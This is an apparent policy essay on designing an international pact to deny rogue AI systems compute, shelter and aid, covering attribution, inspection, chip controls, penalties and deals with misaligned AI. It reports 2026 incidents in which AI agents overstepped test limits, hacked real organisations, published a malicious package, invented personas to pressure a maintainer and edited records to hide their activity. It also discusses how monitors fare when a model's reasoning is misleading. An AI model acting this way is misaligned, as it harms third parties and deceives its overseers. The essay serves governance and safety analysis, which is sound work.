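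Drafters might also plan for a member that can't hold out. Clemenceau's refusal to release Russia gained France nothing, but the British condition of June 1940 was sensible because it focused on the fleet, the asset that would have done the most harm in German hands. For a no-aid pact, the equivalent is compute. The pact could require a government about to give in to first disable its largest data centres or ship out their chips, and other members could offer to take in its leaders and scientists if it did. The French navy honoured its promise to keep its ships from the Germans by scuttling most of the fleet at Toulon when they came for it in 1942, but Britain had no way to know in July 1940 that the promise was sincere.

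## Deciding which AI is the enemy and which dealings are forbidden

The Allies who promised in 1942 not to make a separate peace knew which governments they meant. Resolution 1373 ordered states to stop supporting terrorists without saying who the terrorists were, and governments have disagreed about that ever since. A no-aid pact would have the same problem, so its members would need a rule for deciding when an AI system is rogue, someone to apply the rule, and a list of the dealings forbidden with that system.

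### Why a rogue AI is harder to identify than an invader

The League could find against Italy quickly because the Italian army had openly crossed a border. Proving that an AI is rogue means proving something about its goals, and there is no equally visible sign of those.

The system may also pretend to be something else. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw a small example in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, that was supposed to solve a hacking exercise and had internet access. It tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, invented several people online, and used them to press the project's real maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered carrying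 on under a new identity. The maintainer, who could read the code, still refused. But a minister who receives an offer from a supposed criminal syndicate may have only the offer to judge by.

Governments also have reasons to lie about whether an AI is rogue. One might call a rival's military AI rogue to get the rival's chip supplies cut off. Another might describe a system that escaped from its own laboratory as a routine research project, because admitting the escape would be humiliating and bring in inspectors. Honest mistakes can do just as much harm. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist, while UN inspectors were asking for more time to look for them.

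AI safety researchers disagree about whether people could settle such questions once AI systems are far more capable than humans. Optimists hope that if there are several AI factions, one might side with humans and inform on the others. Pessimists reply that beyond some level of capability, people probably couldn't judge which faction was misaligned, or which proposed remedy would leave humans in charge. An AI may have information that nobody can check. It may also produce an argument so long and complicated that nobody can find the flaw, which could make even debate fail, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.

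The optimists answer that some evidence would be simple, such as records of a system trying to copy its weights out of a laboratory, or experiments showing that it knew the right answer and withheld it. A careful AI would avoid plans that leave such evidence, but that would rule out many of its options.

The optimists' case is strongest in the situation a no-aid pact is meant for, because an AI asking foreign governments for a data centre has already left its developer's machines. Their case is weaker if two escaped AIs accuse each other, though a ban on helping *any* rogue AI means governments need not decide which is worse.

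### How long it took to understand the incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began searching its records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

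Each model's task was to retrieve secret information from a fictional target in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside testing firm. Anthropic's instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Meta blamed its own model's break-in on a similar fault in a test by Irregular (ABC News, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, 2026). Google confirmed three more break-ins only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026).

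| Whose models | When they acted | Who found out, and when | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (three organisations) | April or later | Anthropic, in old test records, 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic (a further incident) | January | Anthropic, while collecting records for outside investigators, August | 9 September |
| Meta (one company) | Meta gave no date | Meta gave no date | 6 August |
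| Google (three companies) | May | Irregular says it told the developers in late July | 18 September |
| Anthropic and OpenAI (AISI's tests) | 25 to 28 July | AISI's security staff, 28 July | 4 August |

Anthropic was able to reach two of its first three victims, and neither had noticed anything. By contrast, AISI's security staff spotted data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but by then the unsanctioned activity had been going on for up to three days.

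Anthropic took longer to decide what the behaviour meant. On 30 July, it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had been told it had no internet access and had mistaken real targets for part of the exercise. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* withdrew the July reading and judged the behaviour misaligned. It found "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and "recklessness", a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

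Mythos 5 was the most worrying case. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. To get the email address it needed for this, it tried to raise money for a phone number before finding a free email service. The model wrote throughout that it was in a simulation, but fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used passwords from one of them to enter a security company's database.

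Anthropic tested that claim by changing the evidence at points in the record and re-running the model from there. Stronger signs that the internet was real made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the rest of the record were much more likely to recognise a real system.

Two other Claude models did similar things for apparently different reasons. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but in most re-runs it kept attacking.

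Anthropic had the models, their written reasoning and tools for examining their internal workings, and it still took six weeks to reverse its first conclusion. Inspectors investigating an AI on a foreign government's servers might have only network logs.

None of these systems was rogue. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that Claude had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what it had done, and its staff could have ended any of the runs. But some runs lasted more than 30 hours with nobody watching.

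### Who should make the finding

If each state judges for itself, as League members did after 1921, nobody can block a finding and a willing government can act within hours, but an unwilling one need never act. In the summer of 2026, a government could have quoted Anthropic's July statement to justify continuing to do business with a misbehaving AI, or its September one to justify cutting the AI off. The weakest-link problem makes this worse, because the government with the most to gain from the AI would be judging whether it was allowed to help.

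Letting members judge for themselves is useful at the start of a crisis, when a member should be free to cut off a suspicious customer at once. But it is dangerous to let members use the same freedom to excuse themselves.

A council could make one decision for all the states in the pact. The League's Council took four days to decide in 1935, and NATO reached a provisional decision in one day in 2001, but in both cases it was obvious that an attack had happened. Hidden activity takes longer to judge. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board found in September 2005 that Iran had broken its nuclear safeguards agreement, three years after an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment site at Natanz.

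A council's voting rule determines who could block its decisions. The agency's board can decide by majority, and no country has a veto. If the permanent members of the Security Council kept their vetoes, they could protect their own AI systems. One of those members is the United States, whose companies built all the models in the incidents of 2026. Under majority rule, a large bloc could declare a rival's system rogue for political reasons. The League's Council found against Italy without Italy's agreement. A pact's council could likewise exclude the accused state's vote, but that state's friends would still vote.

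A technical body would probably make better findings, if it could see the evidence. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents over an initial eight weeks, with wide access to records and staff. Reviewers do not always get this much access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's account for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact their review. It redacted nothing, but a government trying to hide an escaped AI might use such a right.

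Experts can also disagree about the same evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model in the hacking tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested. A technical body would therefore need a standard of proof, such as "more likely than not", and a rule for when its members disagree.

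False alarms would be a problem even for experts who agreed. Suppose inspectors examine 1,000 suspicious systems, of which 10 are rogue. Their test catches 90% of rogue systems and wrongly flags 5% of the others. They will flag 9 rogue systems and about 50 innocent ones, so only about 15% of the flagged systems are rogue. If they retest those systems with a separate, equally good test, about 8 rogue systems and 2 or 3 innocent ones will be flagged again, so just over three quarters of the systems flagged twice will be rogue. But this works only if the two tests make independent mistakes, and a clever AI might fool both in the same way.

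In its search, Anthropic eventually scanned about 481 million records. A first stage selected 9.2 million of them for closer examination. The search found the same four incidents again and nothing else as serious.

Powerful states can also get rid of a technical body they dislike. In October 2017 a joint team from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons concluded that the Syrian government was responsible for a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun that April. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate, and the team shut down before the end of the year.

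The most promising arrangement combines the three designs. Any member could suspend a suspicious customer within a day. A permanent technical body would then have a few weeks to make a finding, which would take effect unless a large majority of the council, excluding the accused state, voted to overturn it. If a state refused to let inspectors see the machines, they could treat the refusal as evidence against that state. A hostile great power could still ignore the finding, but it could no longer stop the body from making one. However, the arrangement would have done nothing about Anthropic's January incident until August, because nobody had noticed it before then. Detecting such incidents sooner would require better monitoring of data centres.

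### Judging conduct instead of motives

The inspectors' task would be easier if the pact ignored motives. Its drafters could define the enemy as an AI system "operating outside any responsible authority", meaning that no identified person or organisation both has the power to shut it down and answers for what it does. Resolution 1540 already applies a similar test to non-state actors.

Under this wording, the pact would not have applied in either July or September, despite Anthropic's change of mind, because the models were running under its authority throughout. Inspectors could also check directly whether a system was under its supposed operator's authority. They could ask the operator without warning to pause the system, then look for copies that kept running.

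An Anthropic experiment gives another reason to concentrate on conduct. The company ran an automatic monitor over the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, in which the model repeatedly claimed that the environment was simulated, and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. What a model writes can also help expose an attack, since the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model had not written about the harm it had caused. Still, a rogue AI could write whatever explanation it liked, so inspectors would do well to look first at what it had done.

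The word "responsible" matters when a model is stolen. If a criminal gang steals a model's weights and runs it, people are in control, so the system is not a rogue AI in the strict sense. The pact could still cover it because the gang answers to nobody. This would also solve the problem of an AI posing as a gang, since a government would have to refuse the customer whether it was a gang or an AI. But if the definition also covered models that governments steal from one another, the pact would become a treaty against espionage, and the states with the best intelligence services would probably stay out.

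A state's own AI agent falls outside the definition, even if it is attacking another country's hospitals. This leaves a serious gap in protection, but other law already deals with attacks by states, and states would never sign a no-aid pact that tried to cover all hostile uses of AI. The harder case is a government that takes in a rogue AI and then claims it as its own. Such a claim could be valid under the pact only if the government registered the system, passed the shutdown test and took legal responsibility for everything the system did, including before it arrived. A government that denied owning an agent found in foreign networks would have to accept that others would treat the agent as rogue and cut off its servers.

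The pact would also cover an escaped system that is harmless, such as a copy of a model that does translations to pay for a rented server. No responsible authority controls the copy, so the pact would forbid renting it the server. This seems harsh, but exempting harmless systems would require inspectors to judge a system's goals, which they were trying to avoid. The sensible answer is to make the duty proportionate. The hosting company would have to switch the server off or find someone to take charge of the system, but its country would face no penalty for an honest mistake.

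Drafters would also need to set a minimum size for the AIs the pact covers. Anyone can download a model whose developer has published its weights, use it to start an agent, and forget about it. A treaty body that had to investigate every abandoned agent would have little time for anything else. A threshold based on compute or capability would exclude most of these agents, but a dangerous AI could stay below it by splitting itself into many small copies.

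A definition based on conduct also fails in Shulman's central scenario, because an AI that had secretly taken over its own controls could let its operators pass a shutdown test. Evidence of misalignment would then be the only warning. The pact could let the technical body open an investigation based on such evidence without requiring members to impose penalties based on that evidence alone.

### The case for bargaining with a misaligned AI

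A total ban on dealings might prevent some bargains that would make everyone safer. If a misaligned AI expects to fail at taking power and to be replaced by a newer model with different goals, it might accept a reward for revealing that it is misaligned, showing where it had sabotaged safety research, or informing on other systems. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, the law professor Peter Salib gives the basic argument: "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one."

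Evidence is probably the best thing to buy from an AI because people can often check it immediately, while a promise not to seize power later is much harder to check. A convincing confession could also persuade a company to stop using a model that everyone had trusted, and give researchers real examples of scheming to study.

Most of these deals would not break a no-aid pact, because their supporters mainly have in mind a misaligned AI that is still on its developer's machines and is therefore not rogue. Drafters could keep such deals legal by banning help only to rogue AI and leaving misaligned AI under human control to its developers and their governments. The objection is stronger once a system has escaped. Some researchers have suggested offering a refuge to escaped AI systems that would rather retire with an allowance than try to take over. Any state that opened such a refuge would break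 a strict pact.

A pact that worked would also reduce what humans must offer for such a surrender, because the AI would have fewer governments to turn to. Suppose an escaped AI thinks it has a 5% chance of eventually getting something worth 100 to it, and a 50% chance of receiving what humans promise if it gives itself up. Staying hidden is worth 5, so it should accept any promise worth more than 10. If it expects a government to give it a data centre, raising its chance of success to 20%, the promise must be worth more than 40. This assumes that the AI weighs risks by expected value, and some systems might settle for much less.

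### Why the deals may fail

The AI has little reason to trust the offer. Researchers routinely test models in invented situations, so an AI may suspect that an offer of payment is another test. Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton have proposed that AI companies mark genuine offers with a credible sign of honesty and compensate models they have deceived for safety research. Private companies also cannot promise much on behalf of governments, which might refuse to honour a deal with a dangerous AI. A treaty body would have more authority, although a later government could still break the agreement.

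It is also unclear who the other party to a deal would be. An agreement with one running copy of a model may not bind the rest, and an escaped AI could hand over one copy for a reward while others stayed hidden.

Payment may even encourage the behaviour it is meant to expose. Transformer points out that an AI offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its past scheming might conclude that it should scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. Salib notes that confessing is also risky for the AI, because its developers may respond by retraining it or keeping it out of use.

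Researchers have only begun to test deals with AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Kyle Fish, who works on AI welfare at Anthropic, gave the model Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks instead of lying to the experimenters. In some versions, an objection came with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of the model's choice. Claude took such deals more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to let it take its objection to Fish. This suggests that offering an alternative can matter even if the payment doesn't. The result is weak evidence of how an escaped system that seeks power would behave, since Claude 3 Opus was in a laboratory and had been trained to be helpful.

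Deals with AI can also be compared to ransoms, which governments pay despite promising not to. The comparison fits an AI that demands servers in exchange for not releasing a disease, because governments would have been better off if it had never made the offer. It fits a confession less well, because if the AI is already misaligned, people are better off knowing and should want it to come forward. A pact could allow governments to reward surrender or evidence but forbid them to give in to threats, though an AI could easily present a threat as useful information.

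### A licensed exception

Members could ban all dealings with a rogue AI except useful ones that the technical body had licensed. A licence might allow a government to talk to an AI to find out where it is running, keep it occupied, or arrange its surrender. Negotiators from at least two rival states would take part, so that none of them could make a private bargain. The licence would expire after perhaps two weeks, and every member would receive a copy of the exchanges.

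The most important rule would limit what members could offer the AI. They could never offer compute, electricity, robots or weapons. Negotiators could offer money, but a third party would hold it until the AI had kept its side of the deal, and it could be spent only on purposes the members had approved. They might also promise to store the AI's weights safely instead of deleting them. An AI determined to take power would refuse these terms, but the members would have lost little by offering them.

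Exceptions of this kind have been abused before. From 1996, the UN let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine while keeping the rest of its embargo in place. An inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the American central bank, reported in 2005 that Saddam Hussein's government had collected about $1.8 billion in illegal surcharges and kickbacks under the programme. The contracts that supplied badly needed food and medicine also hid these payments.

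A government tempted by a rogue AI could use a licence in much the same way, holding official talks about surrender while its intelligence service discussed a data centre. Even honest talks, if kept secret, could lead another government to accept. In the earlier example of the assurance problem, a government accepts once it puts the chance of another accepting above two thirds. News that a rival had spent a week talking to the AI in secret might raise its estimate from 60% to 70%. Members would therefore need to hear about every licence before the talks began, and a government caught in unlicensed contact would have to show that it had given the AI nothing.

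## Detecting aid, punishing it and dealing with states outside the pact

A finding that an AI system is rogue would achieve little if members could not tell who was supplying it. Large data centres show up in satellite pictures, but a government can also help an AI just by keeping quiet about it. Any penalty would also have to work on a state that might already be getting new weapons from the AI.

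### Six kinds of aid

| Aid | How visible it is | Who could withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | High for a large new site, low for a share of an existing one | Countries that make advanced chips, and owners of existing chips |
| Electricity | High for large sites | Mostly the host country |
| Factories and robots | High, but the real customer is easy to hide | The main makers of robots and machine tools, such as China, Japan and Germany |
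| Money | Low | Banks, but only for ordinary payments |
| Legal status | High for a special law, low for a shell company | Each country on its own territory |
| Silence about an escape | Almost none | Only those who know of the escape |

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations brief on checking compliance with AI agreements, says inspectors should start with compute because advanced AI needs a great deal of it, large data centres are hard to hide, and governments can withhold chips. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy.

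Larger data centres are harder to hide. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws roughly 150 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 homes, and needs large substations and cooling equipment. A site with 750 chips draws about one megawatt and would fit in an ordinary warehouse. A government that already owned the larger site could give an AI 1,000 of its chips without changing how the site looked from above.

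Building a factory takes longer than filling a server room, so other states have more time to react. But a robot factory looks the same whether a car company or an AI has ordered the robots, so inspectors would have to trace the orders and payments. Legal status is the hardest thing to withhold, because almost any country can register a company for the AI to use. Other countries can make the company less useful by refusing to deal with firms that have no identifiable human owner, though the poor results of existing rules on company ownership suggest that this would take years.

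Silence helps an escaped AI by giving it time. A government may keep quiet about an escape out of embarrassment, even if it has made no deal with the AI. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government admitted nothing until 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant. Five months later, governments adopted a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents. An escaped AI produces no radiation for other countries to detect, so a government could stay silent for much longer.

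The closest AI equivalent to such a convention is the planned incident channel between the United States and China. As of mid-November, public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A no-aid pact would need a reporting deadline and an incentive for governments to meet it. Members might, for example, agree not to punish a government for any escape it reported within a day, but to treat a concealed escape as aid.

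### What the draft treaty's inspectors would find

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, sets out the most detailed inspection system that drafters could borrow. The draft is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Under the draft, a new international agency would carry out inspections.

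The system starts with a register of chips. Within 120 days, each member would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) into sites it had declared to the agency. It would also have to list the chips' locations, types and serial numbers where available. Members would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until the agency had certified their destruction. The agency would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

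The agency would continuously check how chips at the declared sites were being used. It could post inspectors, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators might have to declare what they were running, and the agency could rerun some of it at its own facility to see whether the results matched. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

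The agency could also interview AI researchers, track where they work, and place resident auditors in high-risk organisations, such as companies that used to do AI research. Anyone who exposed hidden chips or undeclared data centres would have a right to protection and asylum.

The register would reveal some aid to a rogue AI, because an undeclared cluster breaks the rules no matter who uses it. Whistleblowers might reveal even more, since a government secretly building something for an AI needs electricians, engineers and guards, any of whom could report it. But many checks on chip use are meant to distinguish forbidden training from permitted inference, which means running an existing model. If a rogue AI runs without training a successor, its activity may look like inference the treaty allows.

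Rerunning a workload would expose an operator who had lied about it, but not one who truthfully declared a customer's model and never asked who the customer was. Inspectors enforcing a no-aid pact would therefore also need a register of models and the people responsible for each. They could then check a digital fingerprint of the weights on a server against the register, and have the operator disconnect any unregistered model. Companies would dislike this, because many customers run private, modified models whose fingerprints change with every update.

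The size limit has a similar problem. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and 16 H100s would need two years at full speed to do that many, so exempting smaller clusters barely weakens a ban on training. But about 16 H100s are enough to run DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model released in 2024, so an exempt site could hold a complete working copy of a rogue AI. The draft forbids members to network small clusters to get round the limit, but copies in a thousand places could cooperate by exchanging ordinary messages, and inspectors would have trouble noticing. MIRI's later version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes many of its thresholds as guesses that need further study, and a pact against aid would need different thresholds.

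The resident auditors would look for forbidden research. They might notice a laboratory getting results its own scientists could not explain, which would be a valuable clue. But they would not be in the power companies and robot factories where other aid would go.

The If Anyone Builds It draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected secret sites. Each one needs approval from a majority of the agency's 15-member council, on which the five permanent members of the UN Security Council always have seats but no vetoes. The host country then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and officials may meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site. These searches could stop someone from removing the chips, but an AI can also be copied to another site over a network. A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection. Inspectors looking for a rogue AI would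 therefore want the site's connections cut before its operators learned of the inspection.

A no-aid pact could also copy one of the draft's prohibitions almost word for word. It bars members from assisting banned research anywhere by funding it, hosting it, teaching it or providing chips for it. Replacing "banned research" with "a rogue AI" would produce something close to the pact's central promise.

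### Chip controls as a test

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. This is the largest attempt so far to deny compute to a determined buyer, and many chips have still reached China. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips reached China in three months of 2025.

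The methods were fairly simple. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company. The width of Grunewald and Fist's range shows how little is known about the networks that were not caught.

The controls are meant to slow a whole country's AI industry, and they may still have done so despite leaks on this scale. But a rogue AI could manage with far fewer chips. One per cent of the median estimate is 1,400 chips, almost twice as many as in the one-megawatt warehouse.

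Chinese companies also found it easier to rent chips in other countries' data centres than to smuggle them. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get round the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains how the rule works.

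Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or any country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements, with an exception for American companies, for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because they might be diverted.

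"Significant" means a total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, above 12 million. One H100 scores 15,840, so the American threshold is about 758 H100s, or about 47 times the limit of 16 H100s in MIRI's draft. At full speed, 758 H100s could complete the largest training run the draft allows in about 15 days.

A rogue AI could get round the American rule fairly easily. It has no headquarters, and if it posed as a Brazilian software company, the restriction on Chinese customers would not apply. It could also rent 700 chips' worth of computing power at each of ten data centres, since the rule adds sites together only if they are linked. The rule also depends on what the exporter knows, which gives companies some reason not to ask. A no-aid pact would need to require identity checks on every large customer, whatever its country of origin.

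The main lesson from the chip controls is probably that even an obvious gap can take years to close. The rule on renting came four years after the first controls, even though the government had jurisdiction over the world's leading chip designers and had to negotiate with no legislature but its own. Morrison Foerster also describes the government's claims about the legal status of earlier renting arrangements as contestable, so exporters and officials may spend more time arguing about what was legal before the rule.

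### Trade, chips and sabotage

Once members had found a helper, they could stop trading with it, but trade sanctions usually take months to hurt. Members could act faster if they already held some of the helper's assets. Within days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, much of it held in their own financial institutions. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, later said that nobody had predicted the freeze, and a penalty cannot deter a government that does not expect it, however severe it is.

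Cutting off the supply of chips would suit the offence better, but it would work slowly because the helper would keep the chips it had. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, the helper would still have 59% of its original stock after five years. The cut-off would, however, make it harder for the AI to expand. If the AI needed ten times as much compute to become dangerous, a cut-off might keep it from getting there while members decided what else to do.

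The most drastic penalty is to destroy the site. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. If one state tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first covertly, for example with cyberattacks, and if necessary by bombing data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in roughly this position, and that knowing this should discourage them from trying to dominate one another. They recommend making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centres away from cities.

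The If Anyone Builds It draft would make something similar legal. Members with credible evidence that a state was working towards superintelligence could hack its systems, seize its chips or destroy its hardware, normally after trying sanctions. They would have to explain publicly what they were attacking and what would make them stop, and other members would promise not to retaliate. Since the draft defines superintelligence as AI able to destroy humanity, a state sheltering a weaker rogue AI might not clearly qualify. A no-aid pact would have to name sheltering a rogue AI as grounds for action.

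Sabotage would be easier to time under a no-aid pact than in the situation Hendrycks and his co-authors had in mind, where rivals watching an ordinary AI project have to guess when it is about to become dangerous and may attack too early or too late. With a rogue AI, states could treat a finding by the pact's technical body as the signal to attack.

It fits worse in other respects. Bombing a laboratory can set a project back by years, but a rogue AI may have copies elsewhere, so an attack would reduce its compute without necessarily stopping it. An AI that is good at hacking would also be good at defending its host against cyberattacks. Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel are widely believed to have built, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but its makers needed years of preparation and a target that did not know it was under attack.

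Attacks can also lead a government to pursue a programme in secret. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein began a secret and more determined effort to build nuclear weapons. A government that expected others to bomb its data centre would have good reason to hide it or put it under a hospital. If the host were China, Russia or the United States, an attack could start a nuclear war. The host would know that members might well prefer to tolerate the rogue AI than take that risk.

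A rogue AI might even try to provoke such attacks by planting evidence that an innocent country was sheltering it, so that other states would destroy a competitor's data centres.

### Penalties that start by themselves

Suppose punishing a helper would spare the other members 20 units of harm. At first, punishment would do them 5 units of harm through lost trade, but the AI's technology makes the helper more dangerous and adds 3 units to that harm every month. After five months, punishment is no longer worth it.

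If members need three months to detect the aid, one to make a finding and two to agree on a penalty, they will be a month too late. A government that expects this can leave the penalty out of its decision from the start. The same penalty would deter aid if members had agreed on it in advance, because they could then impose it after four months, when doing so would cost them 17 and still be worthwhile.

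A government already helping the AI also needs a reason to stop. Members could waive most of the penalty if it handed over the site within, say, a week, and offer the best terms to the first government to confess. Similarly, under American competition law, the first company to report the others in its cartel can avoid prosecution. The offer would also make each government talking to the AI worry that another would confess first.

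Some penalties could begin without any decision. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, discuss chips that work only with a licence that runs out after a fixed amount of use. Members could punish a helper by not renewing its licences. But existing chips have no such lock, and a very capable AI might learn to break one. American companies would also probably hold the keys at first, and other governments would hesitate to depend on chips that Washington could turn off.

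Members could also deposit assets in accounts held by one another. A member would lose its deposit when the technical body found that it had aided the AI, and no government would have to vote for sanctions against an ally. In the earlier example of an offer worth 20, with other governments expected to accept, the penalty had to exceed 16 if the chance of detection was 50%, so a deposit worth 20 to the member would be enough. Rich countries could afford this more easily than poor ones, so the deposits would have to vary with income.

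Automatic penalties will also punish some innocent states, because some findings will be wrong and an AI might forge evidence to trigger the penalties. Penalties should start automatically only if members can reverse them, as with frozen deposits or suspended chip licences. Any physical attack should require a deliberate decision.

### AI systems that refuse to break the treaty

The AI agents that governments increasingly use for their own work could also make a promise harder to break. In *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi propose agents that generally obey the people they work for but refuse to do anything that would violate a particular treaty. If a state's data centres, customs service and banks ran on such agents, a minister who wanted to give servers to a rogue AI would first have to find people or machines willing to do it.

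This would be a commitment device, a way for a government to limit its own future choices so that others can rely on it. It might replace some of the commitment that NATO gets from troops stationed abroad. People inside the government would resist an order to help the AI.

The other members would need proof that the agents were really in charge. A government could show inspectors a treaty-following model and use a different one for secret work, or give the work to a few trusted officials. An agent that only refused an order to break the treaty would not prevent either workaround. One that also reported the order to the inspectors would prevent some of this evasion, but few governments would install software that reported them to foreign inspectors.

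Agents might also interpret the treaty differently, because governments disagree about what counts as aid and each would be tempted to train its agents on its own reading. Even worse, an agent might itself be misaligned and help the rogue AI it was meant to keep out. Treaty-following agents would therefore be useful only as an addition to human inspectors, at least until people have much better methods of checking what an AI system is trying to do.

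### Which states could host a powerful AI

The more states that could supply enough compute, the worse the weakest-link problem is. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked was in the United States and 15% in China, although it tracked only a fraction of the world's total. Researchers at Oxford University, however, counted 32 countries with specialised AI data centres that year, and governments in the Gulf and elsewhere have been building more.

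If each country had a 95% chance of refusing to host a rogue AI, the chance that all of them refused would be 86% with three possible hosts and 19% with 32. The number of possible hosts depends on how much compute a rogue AI needs, which nobody knows. It also changes over time, because more efficient software lets a smaller site do the same work.

The supply of new chips is much more concentrated. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that American companies design most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them in a couple of plants. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, a state outside the pact would find it almost impossible to make the best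 chips itself.

MIRI's draft treaty would normally bar members from selling AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to any state that had not joined, even for harmless purposes. Members would also need the agency's permission to sell such a state other advanced chips. The team adds that members could ban imports of AI services from outsiders, restrict their access to raw materials and impose ordinary sanctions. Chips wear out and become obsolete, so an outsider's stock would gradually lose its value.

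A member that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and use that time to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. After it left, the other members could still attack it if they had evidence that it was working on superintelligence.

These rules would carry over to a no-aid pact less well than they might seem to. The MIRI team expects outsiders to be short of skilled researchers as well as chips, and thinks a state with little compute would need many years to make up for that with better algorithms. But a rogue AI would bring its own expertise and might find better algorithms quickly. Chips would then be an outsider's only real shortage, and a few thousand might be enough.

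The team also cites North Korea and Iran as good examples of how the world can treat countries that pursue dangerous technology. But North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, which is worrying for a pact that one defection could defeat.

Rules for outsiders would matter far less than whether the United States and China joined. In 1935 one large outsider was enough to make the League's members hesitate to embargo oil. An outsider with most of the world's compute would make the pact nearly pointless.

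### Whether the United States and China would join

The most ambitious recent proposal for a deal between the United States and China is Plan A, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and five colleagues published in July 2026 as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. They present it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In their scenario, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which arrives in 2040. AI companies publish their research, and companies in several countries reach a similar level.

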